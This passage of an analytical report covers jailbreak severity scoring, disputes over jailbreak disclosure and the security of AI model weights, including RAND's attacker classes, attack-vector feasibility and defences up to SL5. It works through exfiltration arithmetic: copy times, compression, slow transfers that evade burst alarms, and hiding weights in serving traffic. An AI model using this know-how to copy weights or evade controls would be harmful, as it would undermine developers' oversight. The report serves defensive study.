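For such cases, raters can raise the level above the one they calculated. Anthropic's reasons for doing so include a new and critical flaw in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another known one. Raters can never lower the level, which prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing result and then explaining it away. But the developer still has plenty of discretion over the scores themselves. The most important judgement is whether the capability gain is zero, because that alone can turn an otherwise high total into CJS-0.

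### Why the date changes the score

To illustrate the role of capability gain, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model on different dates to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers.

In the first two of its three examples, this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model is assumed to be able to find the flaw. The jailbreak counts as serious because it gives the attacker something nobody else has. In the third, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. The model behaves essentially as it did in the first two, but Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and the rating falls to CJS-0.

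The Amazon bypass resembles the third example. If Anthropic is right that the flaws were already known and that weaker models could find and exploit them, the capability gain was probably zero. A jailbreak that led the government to suspend a model worldwide would then get the lowest rating on the scale. Anthropic wrote the scale after that dispute, and capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring, is where its own case was strongest. That is a reason for someone else to check the scores, but not to reject the axis, since models of misuse risk also depend on uplift.

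A jailbreak's score can fall without the world becoming safer, because the scale measures how much extra harm that jailbreak allows, not how dangerous AI models are overall. Suppose only one company's model can find a certain kind of flaw, and a jailbreak of that model is rated High. A year later, a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. The first jailbreak's rating drops, although attackers now have two ways to find such flaws.

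An older scoring system shows what happens without a measure of uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

*V* and *M* are the shares of vendors and models that the technique affects, *R* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* is the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. A technique that worked perfectly everywhere would score 10 even if the answers it produced were available in any library. The score is a sensible measure of a technique's reach, but a government can't use it to judge whether to be alarmed.

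### Lessons from rating software flaws

Security teams have used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Anthropic cites it as a model. Resilient Cyber welcomes a common language for jailbreaks but warns that many organisations misused CVSS by using the score alone to decide what to repair first. It cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity worked no better than choosing at random. CVSS doesn't measure whether attackers are using a flaw or whether they can reach the affected system. The US government has since stopped basing its own repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that accounts for more of the context.

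The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap because it doesn't account for what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique might make a customer-service chatbot write something embarrassing, or make an AI agent with control of a company's servers delete its data. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft also advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. But a developer can't know every customer's set-up, so each customer would have to do part of the assessment. Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never did their part for CVSS.

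It also raises the concern that AI companies are writing the scale for rating their own models. It favors an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

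### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The work of setting a scale instead went to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Both the framework and the draft cover only cybersecurity and compare a jailbreak with the tools that exist at the time.

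| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level answers, or a large acceleration of experts' work | 3: about as capable in an attack as the model without safeguards |
| Final rating | Sum of the four scores, from None to Critical | Sum of a severity score and a likelihood score, from low to critical |
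| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Very high computing costs, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |

The floor and ceiling could be the most important change. In the invented example above, the widely shared jailbreak scored 13 although it gave attackers only slight help. A ceiling would cap the rating of a jailbreak with a small capability gain, however high it scored on the other axes. A floor would set a minimum rating for one with a very large gain, even if it scored low for breadth and discovery.

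The new top score for capability gain is harder to interpret because it depends on how much of the model's own ability the jailbreak recovers. Suppose someone completely unlocks a model that is only slightly better than free alternatives. The jailbreak would score low under Anthropic's draft, since the attacker gains little, but it could score a 3 under the Forum's definition, as Tom's Hardware describes it.

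The Forum also explains that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through ordinary measures, such as its usage policies and standard security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of someone jailbreaking a model to knock a website offline. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it makes the attack better than what they sell.

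The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum also plans to test the framework on a range of jailbreaks. It will be important to see whether people from different companies give the same jailbreak similar scores, because a common scale is of little use if they don't.

### The dispute over disclosure

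Developers can rate only the jailbreaks they hear about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who find serious jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies listen but dispute a jailbreak's severity, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

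Researchers without contacts can fare worse. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for making a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

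OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies grade submissions by criteria that participants can't see. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. These agreements may also prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. This matters because FAR.AI's tests found that combinations of public techniques worked on models from more than one developer.

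Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak could help attackers before the developer has fixed it. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and offer appeals to an independent expert, because a company that wants to advertise strong safeguards has a reason to play down a successful attack. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a higher rating can bring them more money and attention, which is another argument for an independent grader.

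Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the reporting tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but had nowhere to describe a jailbreak method, and that Google didn't promise a response. They also dispute that fixes take so long, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

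The evidence partly supports both sides. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, so a company can respond quickly to a specific weakness. But the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI repaired the earlier ones, which fits Google's view that lasting protection takes much longer. Reports are still useful, because a developer has to know about a weakness to fix it.

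Google DeepMind also questions what outside tests measure. After FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini, Rohin Shah, the company's director of AGI safety and alignment, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of the model's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is reasonable because FAR.AI didn't measure uplift, so the jailbreaks it counted might range from minor to very severe. Outsiders can't tell which are severe without an assessment that someone other than Google can check.

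Anthropic has gone furthest towards what the critics want, but only for cybersecurity. After the suspension, it opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay researchers who use the channel, but they can warn other affected companies and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start deploying protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. It made no such promise for less severe jailbreaks, and it decides how each jailbreak is classed.

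Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to government pressure rather than the size of the risks. Another possible reason is that reporting a software vulnerability helps defenders repair it, whereas there is no comparable repair for a published weapon recipe. This justifies keeping the recipe secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should be unable to say that a weakness existed after it has been repaired.

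For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard and alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while the companies fixed the problems, then receive public credit and a payment funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to make repairs. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated repairs and disclosure for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, but it works only if AI companies choose to take part.

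Governments would still make their own decisions about the most serious cases. Anthropic has promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test new safeguards independently. Officials should therefore be less likely to first hear about a jailbreak from another company. However, the criteria they would apply are not public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models but chose not to release it. Researchers who find another bypass like Amazon's therefore can't look up whether it is serious enough to get a model suspended.

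## How hard is it to steal a model's weights?

Estimates of *W*, the chance of getting access through the weights, rest mostly on the judgement of security experts, because nobody has published a test in which people repeatedly try to steal a leading developer's weights and report how often they succeed. Jailbreaks are easier to measure, since researchers can attack a public model and count the attempts. The experts' published estimates suggest that the better-protected developers could stop most criminals from stealing weights, but not a determined state.

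### One file on many machines

Weights are ordinary data, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the copy works just as well. Copying can also be quick. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, and a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that a thief could covertly copy weights in minutes or hours without the defense it proposes, which is meant to slow such transfers.

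A developer could protect a model's weights very well by keeping them on a machine with no network connection, but then customers couldn't use the model. To serve customers, the developer has to keep the weights loaded in the memory of many machines and accept requests from the internet. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but ordinary processors can only run the model on decrypted weights.

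The developer's own staff also need to work with the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organisation. Each involves different people, suppliers and software, and a thief needs a way in through only one of them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become less common.

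The size of the file helps the defender somewhat. Several terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of text, and nobody can memorise them. This is one reason RAND chose to study weights rather than training data or a model's design.

### How RAND made its estimates

For the RAND report, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues combined published evidence with expert interviews. They put the number of experts at 32 in describing their method, but at 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and six were government specialists in national security. The rest included security professionals from other industries and experts on insider threats.

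The researchers then compiled a list of attack vectors, which are methods a thief could use to get closer to the weights. For the vast majority, they found evidence that someone had carried out the attack in the real world. They included others without public evidence if most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to work, or if several testified that attackers had already used it.

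The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting, planting or pressuring people). RAND warns that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because each may give a thief a separate path to the weights.

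The researchers asked experts to score how feasible each vector is, showed them the provisional results, and revised the scores after feedback and workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it means some scores may reflect the views of only a few people. RAND describes the scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

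### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), defining each class by comparison with a team of a certain size, skill and budget. The last column below shows how many of the 38 attack vectors score 4 or 5, meaning an attacker of that class would have more than a 60% chance of success.

| Class | Comparable team | Time | Budget for the operation | Vectors with over a 60% chance |
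|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy opportunities | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 13 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | 18 |
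| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | 29 |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. Insiders usually have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they make up for it with access. For example, an insider could be a senior researcher who already works with the model.

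The classes also differ in the resources attackers start with. A state agency can draw on legal cover, the power to intercept communications and tools from earlier operations. An attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to develop may cost such an agency very little to repeat. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level, but only a handful at OC5.

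Stealing a model can be much cheaper than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, about eight times the maximum budget of an OC4 operation. Even a state that could afford to train its own model might therefore prefer to steal one.

The novices in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model can have almost $30,000, more than an OC2 attacker's budget. But they have little relevant experience, so most would probably be closer to OC1. This supports treating theft as unrealistic for novices acting alone, as in the invented example above, where their chance of success was 0.1%.

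### What the feasibility scores mean

The next table shows RAND's estimates for one vector from each of three categories.

| Category of the vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Human intelligence | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Physical access | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

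Almost anyone can compromise credentials, so a company has to defend against this whatever kind of thief it expects. Human-intelligence attacks become feasible at OC3, the third of RAND's five attacker classes, where attackers have either money and experience or a position inside the company. Physical attacks are a serious threat only from states, so a company that prepares only for criminals might have no protection against them. RAND says that eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the higher two, although its table lists nine such vectors.

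RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if many obstacles remain, so these percentages are not the chance of stealing the weights. RAND also assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections, plus any particular defence the attack is meant to defeat. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack.

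Suppose a thief needs to complete three independent steps, each with a 60–80% chance of success. The chance of completing all three is 22–51%. If the thief could try three separate routes like this, the chance that at least one would work rises to 52–88%. The same scores can therefore give very different values of *W*, depending on how many steps a theft takes and how many routes the developer has left open.

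Each score also describes the most capable member of a class for that vector. This matters most for OC3, where an insider may be the most capable at one attack and a crime syndicate at another. A single OC3 attacker may therefore not have a good chance of succeeding with all 13 vectors in the first table.

Experts agreed fairly well about conventional hacking and about the three lower classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about state attackers and about attacks that use physical access, suppliers or human intelligence. Most experts thought the feasibility of attacks specific to AI systems was highly uncertain. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers who pose the greatest threat.

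RAND thinks its estimates may be too low. States keep their best methods secret, and many of the national security experts interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes covert theft by a foreign state. A developer would find it much harder to protect the weights if its own government used its legal and physical power to take them.

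### Five levels of protection

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level (SL). The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also withstand amateurs and opportunistic professionals.

| Level | What the system should withstand | RAND's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Reliable against only the most trivial attackers |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Leaves out insiders, one of the biggest risks at this level |
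| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Not possible to achieve in 2024 |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels, since it says only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, not that it "can likely thwart" them. RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers would have to create some of the necessary protections, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

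Experts disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's levels are a compromise between these views. No one has tested whether a system that follows the SL4 list would stop a state.

Later work suggests that SL5 is still some way off. Thiergart co-leads a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that aims to give US developers the option of SL5. In May 2025, she said that the goal was to do this within three years, but that developers were not on track. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that it could take five years of research and development. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described securing weights against the most capable attackers as one of the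 hardest problems in AI security.

Some models that could help with misuse need less protection than this. The primary use case in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a company approaching fully automated AI research, because states would have strong incentives to steal its models or stop rivals from getting them. A state that already has better expertise would have less reason to steal a model that mainly helps novices, although novices could still use a stolen copy if someone published it.

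### Where developers stand now

Companies disclose little about how well their security works, and most of what is known comes from their own claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviewed these claims before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Google DeepMind said it had put SL2 in place, as its framework recommended. xAI said it had met its aim of stopping a motivated non-state actor. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not say which attackers it could withstand. In these statements, no company claimed it could stop a state.

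Anthropic has published more detail, but outsiders still can't check its main claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy then in force, under which Anthropic judged for itself whether it was "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated a higher standard that would protect against states, especially if AI began to speed up progress dramatically. The paper criticises the policy for not setting a numerical target for security. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a company has met its own standard.

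In 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its processes, including those for security, while developing Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. It did not believe the errors posed a significant safety risk for that model, but said the same level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. This is also self-reported, though a company has less reason to invent a weakness than a strength.

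Independent estimates mostly put leading developers at around SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, though a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She said she was giving her own estimate because the companies didn't publish their levels. The forum post mentioned above puts most developers at SL2 or SL3.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, gives a similar but slightly higher estimate, with leading developers' security broadly equivalent to SL3 and some measures closer to SL4. Its main example of these stronger measures comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, so this part of an independent estimate relies on the company's own disclosures. The commentary also cites a series of security lapses at Anthropic that spring as evidence that the company's basic security was weak.

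These estimates don't necessarily conflict with Google DeepMind's claim of SL2, because a company that says it meets a minimum may be well above it. But a developer with several advanced protections can still fall short of SL3 if it neglects a simpler one. None of the estimates describes an outside inspection that could settle the question.

Security also varies widely between companies, which an average doesn't show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment on security. It warned that current protections might not stop sophisticated attackers. Developers also lack governments' classified information about threats, which makes it harder for them to prepare for an attack by a state.

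More auditing would help outsiders judge developers' security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic had committed to third-party audits, but found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Until outsiders can inspect the security, SL3 is a reasonable guess for the better-protected developers and may be too high for the rest.

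That would leave them below the level Anthropic now recommends. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's 2026 policy refers to SL4 in its recommendations for the industry and also recommends guarding against insiders at every rank, including the chief executive. If the estimates are right, no company has yet met all of these recommendations.

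### Why the evidence is weaker than for jailbreaks

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public model, and different teams can repeat the same attack and compare results. Testing a developer's defences against theft, however, requires its permission. Companies hire people to attack their systems, but publishing detailed results could help thieves. As a result, there is no figure for theft like the $58 that a jailbreak of Grok cost in FAR.AI's test or the hours AISI spent on each model.

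Expert judgement is still useful because experts can consider secret attacks that no public test would include. But experts can overestimate or underestimate AI, as the forecasts of virology tests and laboratory work showed. Their estimates of how hard weights are to steal are also harder to correct, since there are no test results to compare them with.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. The *International AI Safety Report* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts one or two leaks. Skilled thieves try to avoid detection, and RAND notes that most of the more advanced intruders remain in a system for years undetected. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one theft in five became public within two years, and two thefts had happened in that time, there would still be a 64% chance that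 neither was public.

A company may also discover a theft and keep quiet about it. People who jailbreak a model often want credit or payment, so many report what they found. Neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to publicise a weight theft, unless the thief wants to distribute the weights.

### Has AI-driven hacking changed the estimates?

RAND scored the 38 attack vectors in 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. It warned that seven of them could change very rapidly: the five specific to AI systems and two that involve compromising credentials.

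*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that weights have become more vulnerable because AI's hacking ability is improving faster than the security around the models. It says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may now rival some of the most sophisticated attackers. It also reports that the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A developer that takes a week to install a security update would have been safe from most new exploits in 2022 but could now be exposed for days.

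*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment, found that offensive hacking was the biggest reason for changes throughout that assessment, including in the appendix on weight security. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models from "very low" to "low". That increase does not show how much the risk of weight theft has changed.

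No revised feasibility table seems to have been published. When RAND returned to the subject in July 2026, it reprinted its 2024 definitions of the five classes unchanged. The definitions can still apply because they compare an attacker with a human team. If a model let one capable hacker do the work of ten experienced professionals, that hacker would move from OC2 towards OC3.

The number of vectors with more than a 60% chance of success rises from two to 13 between those classes. AI probably wouldn't provide the whole increase, because three of the 11 additional vectors involve physical access or human intelligence, and some of the others may depend on infrastructure or inside access that a lone hacker lacks. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before thieves do. It is reasonable to think the 2024 scores are now too low for attackers with access to the best models, but nobody has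 measured by how much.

### Stealing know-how instead

A thief who can't get the weights may be able to steal some of the knowledge that went into them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, examines the theft of techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Stolen techniques can improve several generations of models, but they don't provide a working model immediately, as stolen weights do, and using them takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. They are therefore of little direct use to a novice,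 but they can partly substitute for weights if the thief is a well-resourced state, and a developer that protects its weights but not its research could still lose much of its lead to such a state.

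## What would it take to keep weights from being stolen?

Thieves have many possible routes to a model's weights, so a developer needs several kinds of protection at once. Measures that a company could adopt within about a year may be enough against criminals and most insiders. Keeping out a determined state would also take new buildings, chips with better security features and probably government help, and it would slow the developer's research.

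### What each protection stops

| Protection | What it mainly stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Theft from a forgotten or poorly guarded machine | An attack on the machines that remain |
| Fewer people with access | Bribery, blackmail or password theft aimed at any of hundreds of employees | An insider who still has access |
| Approval by two people | An insider acting alone | Two insiders working together, or a hacker who bypasses the approval system |
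| Hardened interfaces | Using research or customer tools to copy the weights | An undiscovered flaw in the interface |
| Confidential computing | A hacker who controls the computer around the AI chip | Physical attacks on many current chips |
| Limits on outgoing data | Fast copying over the network | Slow copying, or a storage device that someone carries out |
| Insider-threat programme | Employees whose background or behaviour gives some warning | A careful spy with a clean record |
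| Supply-chain checks | Counterfeit or altered equipment and software | Tampering too subtle for inspectors to find |
| Physical isolation | Hacking over the internet, and intruders on foot | Insiders and equipment that was compromised before it arrived |

Some of these protections work much better together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees can copy the weights and a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them. The service then has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one. If the developer cuts access to ten people, the chance falls to about 10%. If any copy also needs approval from two of those ten, the service needs two recruits, and its chance falls to about 0.4%. This assumes that a recruit can't trick a colleague into approving a copy and that nobody hacks the approval system.

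Most employees can do their jobs without direct access to the weights. A researcher can test how a model answers a question by sending it the question and reading the reply. A hardened interface allows this and little else, so a hacker who takes over the researcher's account can use the model but can't easily copy its weights.

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. They stay encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the chip that the rest of the computer can't read. Before it receives the weights, the chip provides cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running.

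Current chips don't fully provide this. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Chips also can't yet stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

### How much do limits on outgoing data help?

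Because the weights are so large, a developer can slow a theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Copying them over the network then takes at least this long:

time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabyte per second, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

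A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Rounding each parameter from one byte to half a byte halves the size of the file, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A thief might accept a loss of quality that a company selling the model might not.

| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | Compressed to half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
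| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 58 days |
| 32 kilobytes per second | About a year | About six months |

The developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

A thief may also copy slowly to avoid attention. With a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief who used only 5% of it would need about 231 days to copy the full model, or 116 days to copy the compressed one. An alarm triggered by sudden bursts of traffic would miss this, so the developer also has to track totals over months. The thief has to stay hidden the whole time and ends up with an older model, but a state that can stay in a network for years might accept both drawbacks.

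The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, provided hardware enforces it and the thief can't switch it off. That is why the SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, treats it as a last line of defence.

Limits this low are hard to maintain while serving the public. Suppose a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second, and a token takes up about four bytes. The developer then has to let out 200 megabytes per second, or a terabyte every 83 minutes. A thief who hid a terabyte of weights in 1% of that traffic would finish in about six days. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that its limits work only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave, and that developers need other controls when it isn't.

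A developer that uses the model mainly for its own research can reduce the traffic leaving the protected machines. For example, it can remove the model's written reasoning before sending out an answer, or keep data-heavy systems on those machines with the model.

Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect other secrets. Thiergart points out that a valuable research insight may be only a couple of lines of code. An attacker could send that out in a fraction of a second, even at 32 kilobytes per second.

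### Protection against criminals and insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and announced that they included such limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections as a precaution, since the company had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Many were already common at security-conscious organisations, including the rules on shared approval and approved software that Anthropic had planned in 2024. The limits on outgoing data were more specific to protecting weights, and Anthropic called them "preliminary".

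In the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

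Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry as a whole. It thinks developers of models that could help create new weapons would probably need something close to SL4, which is meant to stop most standard state operations. But it does not commit to reaching this level on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its protections while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable concern about pausing development, but a less convincing reason not to commit to better security, since a company can strengthen its security without pausing.

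Anthropic plans to research defences against the best-resourced attackers through what it calls "moonshot" projects. It had launched these by April 2026, when it replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. The goals are public targets rather than firm commitments. GovAI reports that Anthropic thinks missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, so the main penalty is to its reputation.

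Other developers now have a more detailed plan to follow. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security measures from NIST. The catalogue includes measures such as:

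- requiring two authorised people to carry out the most sensitive commands
- allowing only approved programs to run
- screening people before they get access, and again at set intervals
- testing regularly whether someone could get data out
- inspecting equipment for signs of tampering.

A separate RAND guide also recommends encrypting the weights and restricting access according to each person's role.

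A developer that adopted all 262 controls would still have gaps. The controls are not meant to stop states, and the new list has 31 attack vectors, while RAND's 2024 list had 38. If the new list comes from the old one, the missing vectors may be mostly those that only states can use, such as the more demanding physical attacks. The number of controls is also a poor measure of security, because Anthropic's 100 could be stronger or weaker than RAND's 262, depending on what each control covers and how well the company carries it out.

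The estimate of six to 12 months is a design goal, and developers may need longer. Even if it is right, a company that waited to improve its security until a model proved dangerous would have to protect the model with weaker security during those months. It makes more sense to start before training the model.

### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard focuses on measures that take years to prepare. More than 100 specialists have contributed, including security staff from leading AI companies, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

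The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. The weights would stay within that network in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run as little software as possible. People and other systems could send requests to the model, but hardware would cap how much data could leave the enclave. Each enclave would have to fit in one building. Anyone who needed to move more data than the cap allowed would have to carry it on encrypted storage devices.

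Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave. Researchers who didn't need direct access to the weights could experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Buildings on this network could be far apart, but traffic between them would pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic.

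The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. They would generally have no windows, and nobody could bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Everyone would enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors to prevent intruders from following employees inside. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a skilled attacker can use to recover information, so the rooms and the racks that hold the weights would both need shielding.

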